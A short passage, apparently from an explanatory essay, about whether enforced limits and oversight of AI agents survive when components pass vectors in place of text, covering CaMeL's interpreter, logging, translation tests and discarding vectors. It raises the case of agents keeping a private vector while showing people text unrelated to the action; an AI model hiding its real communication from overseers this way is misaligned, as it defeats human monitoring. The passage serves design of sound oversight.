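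Enforced limits would mostly still work if components exchanged vectors instead of text. Software could still refuse to send an email to an unapproved address, because the request to send it must be in a form the software can parse. It could also record which component sent a vector and which received it. But CaMeL's interpreter can require the reading model to return only an email address, and it could not enforce this if the model returned a free-form vector.

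A translation model could turn each vector into words, and designers could test the translation by giving the receiving component only those words. If the component then acted differently, the translation had left out something that mattered. If it acted the same way, the translation was probably sufficient for that task, though the vector might still contain information that would matter for another task.

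The agents could instead keep a vector for their own use and a text version for people. That would recreate the problem with the appointment, because the text could be clear but unrelated to the action. To prevent this, designers could discard the vector and pass on only the text, so the next component has to work from the same words people can read.
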